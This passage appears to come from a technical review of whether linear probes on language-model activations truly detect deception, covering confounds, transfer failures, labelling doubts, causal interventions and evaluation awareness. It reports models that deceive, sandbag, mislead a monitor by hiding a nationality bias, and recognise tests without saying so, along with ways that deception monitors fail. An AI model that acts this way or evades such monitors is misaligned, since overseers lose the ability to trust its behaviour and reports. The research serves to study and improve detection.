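Researchers can also match the instruction and vary the answer. DolusChat, an earlier dataset, pairs a truthful and a dishonest reply to the same system prompt and user message. The instruction can't explain a probe's success on such pairs, but any difference in the text of the replies could.

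*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* compared the two situations. It collected 8,916 answers from three models, which answered each question once as a normal assistant and once in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In this version, the system prompt alone reveals which answers are true. The researchers then placed both answers under the role-play prompt, so that the prompt no longer distinguished them. They retrained eight earlier probes. The results below are for four of these and one new probe on Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC of 1 means that every true answer scored above every false one.

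| What the training examples contrast | Each answer under its own prompt | Both answers under the role-play prompt |
|---|---|---|
| honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| the model's replies when asked whether it had just lied | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| truthful and dishonest replies to one prompt (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 |
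| true and false statements, with some prompts demanding falsehoods (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The probes whose training data tied the label to an instruction fell below chance when the prompt was the same for both answers. The probes trained on differences between answers barely changed. One exception to this pattern was a probe trained on role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason to deceive, which fell only from 0.941 to 0.819.

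### A classifier that sees only the text

A classifier trained only on the words of the answers shows how well the text predicts the label. If it is as accurate as the probe, the probe's success is no evidence that the layer encodes anything beyond the wording.

*Pressure-Testing* used a logistic regression on word frequencies as a baseline, with rare words weighted more heavily. The baseline's AUROC was about 0.56 for the smallest Gemma model and 0.48 for the largest, while the probes scored 0.999 or more. Word choice therefore can't explain the probes' scores. But word frequencies ignore word order and miss much of what makes a style recognisable, so a language model trained to classify the same answers would be a more demanding baseline. A text classifier also can't rule out the instruction as an explanation unless its input includes the instruction, and in this design it would then score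 perfectly.

### Untrained networks and fine-tuned ones

An untrained network with the same architecture and random weights has learned nothing about deception. If a probe on its layers can separate the two conditions, the label must be fairly easy to recover from the input tokens. This could happen with honest and dishonest instructions, because even random attention heads carry some information from the system prompt to later tokens. If the probe fails on the untrained network, the result is less informative. Training improves how a network encodes wording, format and instructions along with everything else, so a probe could still be relying on any of them when it succeeds on the trained network.

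If the two conditions come from two different networks, they need a different baseline. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. Probes separated the two copies' activations almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.9997. But probes also detected fine-tuning itself, whatever the training data contained, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 from layer 1 onwards. We should therefore expect near-perfect separation between two copies fine-tuned on almost any data.

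Zolfaghari argues that this trace lies mostly along different directions from the honesty-related signal. Even so, the AUROC dropped to near chance when the questions were paraphrased, which suggests that the honesty-related direction depended heavily on phrasing.

### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed by memorising which inputs have which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this for probes that identify the part of speech of each word in a sentence. They gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can predict these random labels in new sentences if it recognises the word and has memorised its label.

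The shuffled labels of a permutation test serve a different purpose. There the labels follow no rule, so a probe should score at chance on held-out data. A control task has a rule that a probe can memorise, and its held-out score shows how much memorising the probe can do. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control task the probe's selectivity. They measured it on ELMo, an older language model:

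| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, and could memorise almost everything. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0), perhaps because words are easier to identify in the first layer.

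Two later papers criticise the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves the control task for every word in the training set, so the task may be too unlike real language to be a fair comparison. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) finds that control-task accuracy falls substantially when the language model has random weights. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on both the probe's capacity and how well the layer identifies words, and selectivity reflects both.

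A deception study could build a control task from 20 system prompts that have nothing to do with honesty. It would label ten at random as A and the rest as B, then train a probe to predict the label from the answers to some questions and test it on the answers to others. A high score would show that the probe can recognise individual prompts and memorise their labels. If the main dataset contains only one honest and one deceptive prompt, this memorisation could also explain the deception score. A low score on the control task would not rule out a confound such as obedience to the instruction, because a probe can learn to detect obedience in general without memorising individual prompts.

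### Testing within subgroups

If a confound varies within both conditions, a researcher can hold it constant by testing the probe separately in each subgroup, or stratum. Suppose 80% of the deceptive answers in a dataset involve role-play, and 20% of the honest ones do. A probe that detects only role-play has an AUROC of

$$\frac{1 + (0.8 - 0.2)}{2} = 0.80$$

over the whole dataset, but 0.5 among the role-play answers and 0.5 among the rest.

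The opposite error is also possible. Suppose deception raises a probe's score by one standard deviation in both strata and role-play lowers it by 1.67. The deceptive answers gain from the deception, but more of them lose from role-play, and the two effects cancel: the mean score is the same for honest and deceptive answers. Within each stratum, the AUROC is 0.76. To get the overall figure, we can sort all pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer by stratum. Both answers come from the same stratum in 32% of pairs, where the deceptive answer scores higher 76% of the time. In 64% of pairs only the deceptive answer involves role-play, and it wins 32% of the time. In the other 4% only the honest answer does, and the deceptive one wins 97% of the time. The overall AUROC is then

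$$0.32(0.76) + 0.64(0.32) + 0.04(0.97) \approx 0.49.$$

An audit of the whole dataset would find nothing, although the score carries the same information about deception in both strata.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He et al.) reports a version of this in activation vectors from chest X-rays, some of which showed a chest tube. Chest tubes treat pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), so 88% of the images with a tube also showed that condition, compared with 11% of those without. The researchers used LEACE to give the activation vectors of images with and without tubes the same centroid. A linear probe for tubes, trained and scored on those same images, then had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. But a classifier that was also given the diagnosis could detect tubes in new images with an AUROC of 0.771 within diagnosis groups.

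These two figures differ in more than stratification, because the second comes from new images and from the better of a linear and a nonlinear classifier. A linear classifier alone reached 0.606 within the groups. He and colleagues also prove that the problem does not depend on nonlinear classifiers. If the attribute and the diagnosis are associated, and the average activations still differ by diagnosis, then centroids that are equal overall must be unequal within at least one diagnosis group.

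A test within strata needs both labels in every stratum. If every deceptive answer follows an instruction to deceive and every honest answer follows an instruction to be honest, each stratum contains only one label, and no statistical adjustment can separate the instruction from the deception. The researcher has to collect the missing combinations, such as lies told without an instruction to lie and honest answers given despite an instruction to deceive. These may be rare. In the X-ray study, each test set of about 3,850 images had only 34 with a tube and no pneumothorax.

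### Transfer and reversed cues

Testing a probe on a dataset built in a different way rules out, as an explanation of its success there, any cue that only the training data contain. The researcher doesn't need to know what the cue is, which is the main advantage of this control over stratification. *Pressure-Testing* trained probes on three datasets and tested each on all three. One used instructions to lie, another had characters deceive in role-play, and the third, based on a benchmark called MASK, contained answers that contradicted what the model seemed to believe. These are the AUROCs for the largest Gemma model:

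| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Every probe was essentially perfect on its own kind of data, but only one was clearly better than chance on another kind. Two scores were far below chance, like the bottom row of the table at the start of this section. Retraining each probe at the layer that suited the target dataset did not improve transfer on average, so the choice of layer wasn't the main problem.

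A researcher who suspects a particular cue can build a dataset that reverses it. *Stress-Testing* did this for three:

- **Likelihood.** True answers are usually the ones a model finds more probable. Here the prompt contained examples in which false answers earned a reward, which made the false answer more probable.
- **The persona's belief.** The system prompt gave the model a persona who privately held a false belief, for instance that 7 × 6 = 13, and might or might not say so.
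- **Compliance.** The prompt asked for the answer in square brackets, and the correct answer came in round ones, so only the wrong answer followed the instruction.

The probes had the most trouble with compliance. Seven of the eight earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, ranking the obedient wrong answer above the disobedient right one in most comparisons. The eighth scored 0.956 here, but its AUROC on the original role-play data was 0.196, well below chance. The DolusChat probe scored only 0.032, although it had been very stable when the prompts changed.

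The new probe scored 1.000 on all three tests. Its training data included questions for which the system prompt required the wrong answer, which separated obedience from truth, so this result was expected. Its score of 0.976 on the role-play answers is better evidence, because the training data contained no such personas. Other cues probably remain unidentified. In Gemma 4, the probe applied to the model's reply when asked whether it had lied was nearly perfect on all three tests, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the role-play prompt.

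### Why deception probes transfer poorly

These failures could mean that the training data were too narrow, that there are several kinds of deception with different internal signatures, or that the probes had learned something other than deception.

The main evidence that narrow training data makes probes fragile is an experiment with writing styles in *Pressure-Testing*. A probe trained on plainly written answers from the largest Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.993 on plain answers. When the system prompt also specified one of eight styles, such as pirate, slang or sarcastic, the probe's average AUROC fell to 0.485. A new probe, trained with answers in four of the styles added, averaged 0.983 on the other four. The paper concludes that the fragility was an artefact of the training data.

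However, the failure was at layer 27 and the success at layer 34. At layer 27, a probe trained only on plain answers averaged 0.485 on the four unseen styles. At layer 34, a plain probe already averaged 0.921, and style-varied training added 0.062. The change of layer therefore accounts for most of the recovery, and style-varied training for a modest but useful part. The paper also acknowledges that the improved probe may simply have learned a more robust way to recognise the deceptive prompt.

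Natarajan and colleagues argue that there are several kinds of deception. They started from the honest and dishonest instructions in the 2025 experiment and wrote more specific pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, including evasion, concealment and lying under pressure. They trained a probe on each pair in Gemma 2 9B and tested the probes on ten deception datasets.

| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
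|---|---|
| original instruction pair | 0.689 |
| best single probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| best type-specific probe for each dataset, chosen on the test data | 0.797 |

Choosing probes on the test data inflates the last figure, so the researchers also generated a new dataset for each type. The probe made for a type ranked among the top three on its own dataset in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three expected by chance, and it beat the original probe in 12. This is reasonable evidence that matching the probe to the type helps for some types, though many probes did well on several of the datasets.

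In a wider analysis of 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues take this to mean that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of an answer. But a probe that only recognised the kind of instruction would give the same result, and some of their examples suggest this explanation. The original probe flagged much innocent fiction as deceptive, as well as a truthful answer about the Boeing 737 MAX from a model told to act as a company spokesperson.

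*Pressure-Testing* offers a geometric argument against a single deception direction, but the argument does not support that conclusion. A probe restricted to the direction in which the activations vary most reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, and exceeding 0.90 in every model took about five such directions. However, the direction of greatest variance need not be the one that separates the conditions, and an unrestricted linear probe, which also scores answers along a single direction, reached 0.998 or more. The poor transfer between datasets is much better evidence that no one direction works for all of them.

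*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) gives evidence that the kinds of deception have something in common. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on role-play scenarios in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on sandbagging and on two insider-trading datasets. They described the role-play activations using 100 principal components, the perpendicular directions that capture the most variance. They then searched for a small set of these components that would let a probe transfer well while still being trained only on role-play.

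| Components available to the probe | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| all activations, no selection | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by a language model from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| about 15 chosen with labelled target data | 0.929 | 0.832 |

With the best components, the role-play probe performed nearly as well as one trained on the target data. The role-play data therefore contained transferable information, but ordinary training gave more weight to other directions. When Yoo and Skapars kept the components that the original probe weighted most heavily, the probe transferred no better than it did without selection.

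Someone who has no examples of the deception they want to catch cannot use target labels to choose components. The version without target labels used a language model to examine the inputs that activated each component most and least, and to judge whether the contrast would generalise. This version recovered 78% of the possible gain on the insider-trading report and 25% on sandbagging. These results come from one model and one training dataset.

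Of the three explanations, only a correlate readily explains the scores far below 0.5. If different kinds of deception had unrelated directions, the scores would be near 0.5, as they are in several cells of the transfer table. But tests don't support every proposed correlate. *Pressure-Testing* checked whether its probes were detecting the model's uncertainty about the next token. Removing the part of the activations related to that uncertainty lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

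Narrow training data and a mistaken correlate overlap as explanations, since a probe can rely on a correlate only while the training data fail to separate it from deception. Different kinds of deception may explain some of the remaining shortfall in performance, but the size of that shortfall is hard to judge. Natarajan and colleagues found that probes trained directly on a target dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Those probes could use cues peculiar to each dataset, however, so their scores are not a fair ceiling for a general detector.

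### Whether the label means deception

All these experiments assume that the researcher knows which answers are deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers currently lack examples they can label with confidence. They define strategic deception as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve some outcome. That definition depends on what the model believes and intends, and a system prompt does not guarantee that the model has a particular belief or intention.

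They describe three ways a label can be wrong. One is that a deceptive-looking response may be a reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. In a less obvious case, a model learned to summarise loan applications while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but its reward still favoured some nationalities. It began to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. This fooled the monitor, but the model could have either planned the concealment or acquired a habit.

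A model told to play a deceptive character may be following the instruction without intending to mislead anyone. A prompt can also sometimes change what the model appears to believe, so an answer that contradicts its usual view may be sincere in that context.

One reply is to detect lies instead of deception. *Stress-Testing* does this by asking each model every question five times as a normal assistant and keeping only the questions it consistently gets right. An answer that contradicts this default belief then counts as a lie, even if the persona the model is playing would believe it. This label is much clearer, and the researchers defend it on safety grounds, because a falsehood can do a user the same harm whatever the reason for it. But it covers different cases from deception, since it includes an actor reading lines and excludes someone who misleads with carefully chosen truths. Smith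 and colleagues expect detecting lies to help but to leave much of the difficulty, because researchers still have to establish what the model believes.

Researchers could also take the label from the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models but doubt that it will remain a complete solution. Training a model to deceive doesn't solve the problem either, because researchers must still find out that model's beliefs and goals. Zolfaghari, for instance, does not claim that the models trained on wrong answers still knew the right ones.

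One can also accept the limitation and call the probe a monitor for deceptive instructions, as *Pressure-Testing* suggests. Such a monitor could be useful if an operator had secretly told a model to mislead its users. The greater worry in AI safety is a model that deceives without being told to, and instructed examples give little assurance about that case. *Pressure-Testing* also tried to build a sandbagging dataset, but dropped it because the models rarely complied. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) studies the problem more directly by training probes on spontaneous and instructed deception and testing whether each transfers to the other.

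Smith and colleagues suggest testing behaviour in closely related situations. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may have misled its owner into thinking it needs the toilet. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. Similarly, a researcher could vary what a model has reason to think its audience already knows. A model that makes a false statement to create a belief should change what it says when the statement can't create that belief, whereas a model that makes the statement by reflex should keep making it. Researchers would then label each case by how the model's behaviour depends on its audience, which is closer to the definition than the wording of a system prompt. These tests take far more work per example than writing pairs of prompts.

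*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* raises the deeper objection that deception, which describes a system in terms of beliefs and aims, may not correspond to any single internal variable. A chess program that searches through possible moves can be said to know that one move is better than another, yet no single part of the search stores that fact. If strategic deception is like this, even perfectly labelled examples might not yield a probe that works in general.

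The essay proposes studying simpler capacities that strategic deception probably requires, such as modelling what the user believes or recognising the model's own situation. Some of these are easier to label. For example, a researcher can decide what the user in a prompt knows, and can vary it independently of the instruction, the topic and the truth of the answer. A probe for the user's knowledge would not be a deception detector, but the researcher would know what its label meant.

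## Testing whether the network uses what a probe can read

Even with perfect labels and no confounds, a successful probe shows only that a researcher can predict a variable from a layer's activations. The network may compute its output from something else. Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain data, and Ritchie and colleagues have examined how researchers reason from decoding to stronger conclusions.

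### From decodable to represented

They call the inference the decoder's dictum: if a researcher can decode some information from neural activity, that is strong evidence that the activity represents the information. By a representation they mean an internal state that carries information and has a function in the system because of the information it carries. They reconstruct the case for the dictum from four premises:

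1. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart from patterns of activity, those patterns contain information about the conditions.
2. If a group of neurons encodes something in its joint activity, there must be some way to decode it, or it would not be a code.
3. A state represents something if it carries information about it in a format the system can use.
4. Linear classifiers are similar enough to the brain's own decoding that whatever they can read is in a usable format.

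If all four hold, successful linear decoding is good evidence of representation.

Ritchie and colleagues object mainly to the fourth premise. Neuroscientists already distrust nonlinear classifiers because these can extract information that the brain could not use. Linear classifiers have a milder form of the same fault, since they will use any weighted sum of voxels that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain computes anything like it.

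Neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) are known to encode the orientation of lines, and classifiers can decode the tilt of a striped pattern from fMRI data. But it is unclear why this decoding works, because neurons that prefer similar orientations sit together in columns too fine for an ordinary scan to resolve. Voxels may sample the columns unevenly, V1's map of the visual field may have its own biases, or the edges of the pattern may produce distinctive activity. So even in a region that represents orientation, successful decoding does not show that the classifier uses that representation.

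Ritchie and colleagues cite six studies and reviews that state or imply the dictum, as evidence that working scientists rely on it. The dictum fails even when restricted to the regions where decoding works best. In one study, classifiers identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, the area specialised for motion. Failed decoding is equally unreliable as evidence that a region doesn't encode something. In macaques, recordings from single neurons show that certain areas strongly encode face identity, but researchers could not decode it from fMRI scans of the same areas.

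A better reply uses evidence from behaviour. In one experiment, researchers could decode the category of a shape from two visual areas, but only one area's decoding depended on whether the person answered correctly. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as evidence that the brain uses the information in that area, but they do not consider it sufficient, because information can correlate with behaviour even when it is in a format that later areas cannot read directly.

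The researchers would instead use a psychological model to connect the structure of the activations to behaviour. For example, people should respond more slowly to pictures whose activity patterns lie close to the boundary between two categories, and two studies found that they do. The researchers present such results as a promising direction but not as proof of representation.

*A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis* adds that a classifier's solution varies from one run to the next, so it is risky to infer what the brain uses from the classifier's weights. Probes on language models can be unstable too. When *Decodability is Not Causality* strengthened the penalty on a logistic regression probe, the probe's training accuracy stayed at 98% or more, but only about 4 of its 30 most heavily weighted features stayed the same.

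### Changing the activations

In a LayerNorm model, a probe can decode a variable from the all-ones direction even though later layers cannot read it there, which is a clear counterexample to the dictum.

With a network, unlike with a brain scan, a researcher can also stop the computation at any layer, change the activations, and run the remaining layers with everything else unchanged. In the table, $x$ is an activation vector, $x'$ is the vector from another input at the same layer, and $v$ is a direction of length 1.

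| Intervention | New activation | What a predicted change in output shows |
|---|---|---|
| adding a direction (steering) | $x + \alpha v$ | a push of size $\alpha$ along $v$ is enough to change the output |
| removing it (ablation) | $x - (v\cdot x)v$ | the output depended on something along $v$ |
| swapping it between inputs | $x + (v\cdot x' - v\cdot x)v$ | the difference between the inputs along $v$ is enough to change the output |
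| erasing a concept at every layer (concept scrubbing) | a new erasure at each layer | the network relied on linearly readable information correlated with the concept |

Each test needs a control, because almost any damage to a network changes its output somewhat. The usual control is an equally large change along a random direction.

Concept scrubbing, which takes the most work, erases a concept from the input to every layer. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues used it to erase part-of-speech information (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from several language models. They fitted and applied an erasure at the first layer, used the resulting activations to fit one at the next layer, and so on. Each erasure changes the activations that reach the next layer, so the later erasures might have failed if they had fitted them all on the unmodified model.

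Erasing the directions that carry linearly readable part-of-speech information raised the prediction error of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69. This is strong evidence that the model relies on the erased information. If the error had not risen, the model might still have used part-of-speech information in a nonlinear form.

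Belrose and colleagues also erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. Erasing it did the most damage at layer 11, although linear probes read part of speech best at earlier layers. So the layer where a probe scores highest is not necessarily the one where the information matters most to the output.

### What else an intervention removes

A probe's direction may carry more than the intended variable. In the earlier example of a probe confounded by an instruction, the fitted probe weighted deception and the instruction 1 to 3. Ablating the probe's direction removes 90% of the squared length of the instruction's effect, but only 10% of the squared length of deception's effect. The output could then change because the model stopped following the instruction, even if it made no use of the deception signal.

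Cruder methods of erasure remove even more. When Belrose and colleagues scrubbed the same LLaMA model with an older method that ignores correlations between units, the error rose to 3.24 bits per byte, compared with 1.73 for LEACE. A model that predicts from token frequency alone does better, at 2.90. With only the older method, they would have overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech. In BERT, another older method removed 360 dimensions where LEACE removed 17, and it did the most damage at layer 6 instead of layer 11.

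Ablation can also miss information that the network uses, because later layers may compensate for a removed direction. If a researcher removes information at one token, attention heads can sometimes retrieve it from another token, or a later layer can recompute it. An unchanged output after a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information.

### Activations outside their normal range

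An intervention can also change the output by activating a unit that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Suppose $v$ has length 1, a unit computes $\max(0,\, v\cdot x - 3)$, and $v\cdot x$ lies between –2 and 2 on all ordinary inputs, so the unit always outputs zero. If a researcher adds $4v$ to $x$, $v\cdot x$ rises to as much as 6, and the unit becomes active on some inputs. The output may then change as predicted, but only because of a unit that plays no part in ordinary processing.

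Grant and colleagues found that many common interventions push activations outside their natural distribution (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025). Some of these departures are harmless because later layers ignore them. To study the harmful ones, Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways like the unit above in four language models (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026). The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off showed which interventions had depended on them.

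Measuring how far an altered activation lies from natural ones did not work as a safeguard against misleading successes. On a task where the model chose between "he" and "she", distance to the nearest natural activation identified them with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, which is below chance, because misleading successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did.

A better test limited each later neuron to the range of values it took in ordinary runs with the same output, then measured how much of the model's decision disappeared. It reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons outside those ranges. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

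It is less clear how often this happens in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one task and one method. That method searched for an effective direction after Liu and Chen had excluded the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. These figures may be too low, since the check can miss pathways whose neurons stay within their normal range.

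One remedy is to keep the altered activations similar to those the network normally produces. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method that moves activations along the curved surface where those normal activations lie, instead of in a straight line between two class centroids.

### Changing a state or only the answer

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether a model goes on to compute with an edited internal value. They fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. At one step, they flipped the model's internal value for this bit but left the written text unchanged. If the model computes from the internal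 value, its next state should be the result of applying the next move to the edited state.

When the edit should have changed the next state, the model gave the predicted state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another. Equally complex edits in random directions produced the predicted state about 2% of the time. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit had not just inserted a fixed answer. Because the models had been trained to write out their states, these results show what a successful test looks like but don't show how common such states are.

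Ordinary steering gave a different result. The researchers gave a Llama model ten English words with the wrong Spanish translations, then steered it towards translating correctly. They ran the same test on a Qwen model, using the past tense. The steering vectors that worked were 26 times as long as the typical difference between activations on correct and scrambled prompts in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen. Vectors as long as that difference had little effect. Inserting the activation from a correct prompt at the same layer and token produced less than 2% of the gain from also inserting such activations at all the remaining layers.

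That single activation may have failed partly because later layers could still read the scrambled examples at other tokens. Even so, steering changed the answer without recreating the model's normal activation at that point. Steering experiments should therefore report the size of the added vector relative to the natural difference between conditions.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

*Decodability is Not Causality*, a study from September 2026, examines which parts of a probe's direction affect the model's answers. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, so the setting involves deception, but the probe detects whether a statement is true. At layer 20, it separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

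The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few features, which are directions chosen from a set of 16,384. They ranked the features twice, first by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights and then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. They then removed different groups of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

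| What was removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| features contributing most to the probe's score on these inputs | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| features high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| features most aligned with the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| features the answer was most sensitive to | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Alignment with the probe's weights thus poorly predicted which features affected the answer. But a feature that aligns closely with the probe but is rarely active contributes little to the probe's score or the answer. The features that contributed most to the score were also the most effective at flipping answers, and removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. These results suggest that the model uses this direction, despite the paper's title.

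Removing the features did not make the model more honest. In a test with the features that ranked high on both lists, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way, while accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The researchers treat the consistent direction as a sign of causal control. However, the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so most answers could only change to "False". About 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones changed, a much smaller imbalance than 86 to 4. The results also come from only one model and one layer.

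### Good detectors and good steering directions

The direction that best detects a behaviour is not necessarily the one that best produces it. In the earlier example where a second unit helped only by cancelling noise, the best detector subtracted 0.9 times that unit from the first. Adding the detector's direction to the activations would lower the second unit, which the condition never changes. Adding the difference in means, $\Delta$, would change only the first unit.

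*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (October 2026) compared detection and steering for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers scaled each steering vector so that one unit moved the average example without the behaviour to the average example with it. They then measured the effect on the model's own "yes" or "no" judgement of whether a steered transcript showed the behaviour. They also had another language model rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly the model's new replies under steering showed it.

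| Behaviour | Best detector on new data (AUROC) | Best at shifting the model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| deception | logistic regression, mean-pooled (0.722) | difference in means |
| high-stakes situations | logistic regression, mean-pooled (0.774) | difference in means |
| sycophancy | difference in means, last token (0.879) | attention probe |

The ranking for deception and high stakes fits the explanation above. The ranking for sycophancy is reversed, perhaps because the replies differed mainly in their final words and averaging over tokens diluted that difference. The researchers never steered with the last-token probe that detected sycophancy best, so the reversal may reflect which directions they tried.

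Shifting the model's judgement often left its behaviour unchanged. On new deception data, the ratings of its replies moved by at most 1.4 points, and on new high-stakes data they rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. For sycophancy on arithmetic questions, one unit of the difference-in-means direction raised the rating from about 1 to 9.4 but moved the model's judgement in the opposite direction. The replies also became much less coherent. A study that measured only one of these effects could have reached the opposite conclusion about whether steering worked. (Nobody checked the ratings against human ones, and the experiments tested only whether steering induces a behaviour, not whether it suppresses one.)

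### The part of a concept vector that drives report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the easily decoded part of a representation can differ from the part the network uses. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most directly makes the model more likely to produce that token later, averaged over many contexts. They call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

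The vector for a concept was the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]", minus the average activation for 100 other concepts. Each vector was then split into a J-space part, which typically held only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder.

The researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped the vector for its chosen item with the vector for another item. Swapping only the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping only the remainder of the vector did so in 5%. When they also held the relevant J-space values at their original levels throughout the network, swapping the remainder had no effect. Later layers had apparently been using the remainder to reconstruct the concept in the J-space, an example of how later processing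 can obscure what an intervention did.

The J-space has an advantage in verbal report partly because the researchers defined its directions by their effect on output. They also rescaled all the changes to the same size, which may have made the small J-space part unnaturally large. Reasoning through an unstated step is a stronger test. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must first identify a spider. Replacing the J-space direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 such prompts, swapping the J-space part of the unstated concept's vector redirected the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector did so in 28%, or in 6% when the J-space values were held fixed.

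Whether the model uses information also depends on the task. For a Spanish passage, the J-space contained "Spanish" whether the task was to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the passage or detect a switch to another language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the answers to the first two tasks but had almost no effect on the others. Continuing the passage still required information about its language, so the model must have used information from elsewhere.

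### A scale of claims

These results suggest four claims that a researcher can make about a layer and a variable, each needing its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The activations differ between conditions | a mean-level or pattern test finds a difference beyond chance | how well it predicts new cases |
| The variable is decodable | a stated kind of probe beats chance on held-out data, after correction for any search over layers | whether the probe reads a confound |
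| The signal is specific to the variable | the probe still works when the researcher matches or reverses likely confounds, and on data built in another way | whether the network uses the signal |
| The network uses the signal | changing it by a natural amount alters a stated output as predicted, and control changes do not | whether other outputs depend on it |

The fourth claim does not imply the third. If a probe detects an instruction to deceive, removing the probe's direction may well change the model's answers, because the model uses the instruction. To claim that a model uses its own representation of deception, a researcher needs evidence for both claims.

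By this standard, results from many of the deception probes in the previous section support the second claim but not the third. *Decodability is Not Causality* provides some evidence for the fourth claim about its truth probe, but only for true-or-false answers when the model is instructed to deceive.

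## What a probe result can support in an evaluation report

AI developers now publish readings of their models' activations in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. They often use these readings to check whether the model recognises a test without saying so. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results overstate how well it will behave in real use.

Evaluators can count how often a model says it suspects a test, but the model may still recognize tests when that count falls. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on this measure. But in a system card passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic called the result confounded because other analyses suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. The card also has sections on suppressing the model's internal representations of evaluation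 awareness and on estimating the awareness that the model does not state.

### Reading activations as text

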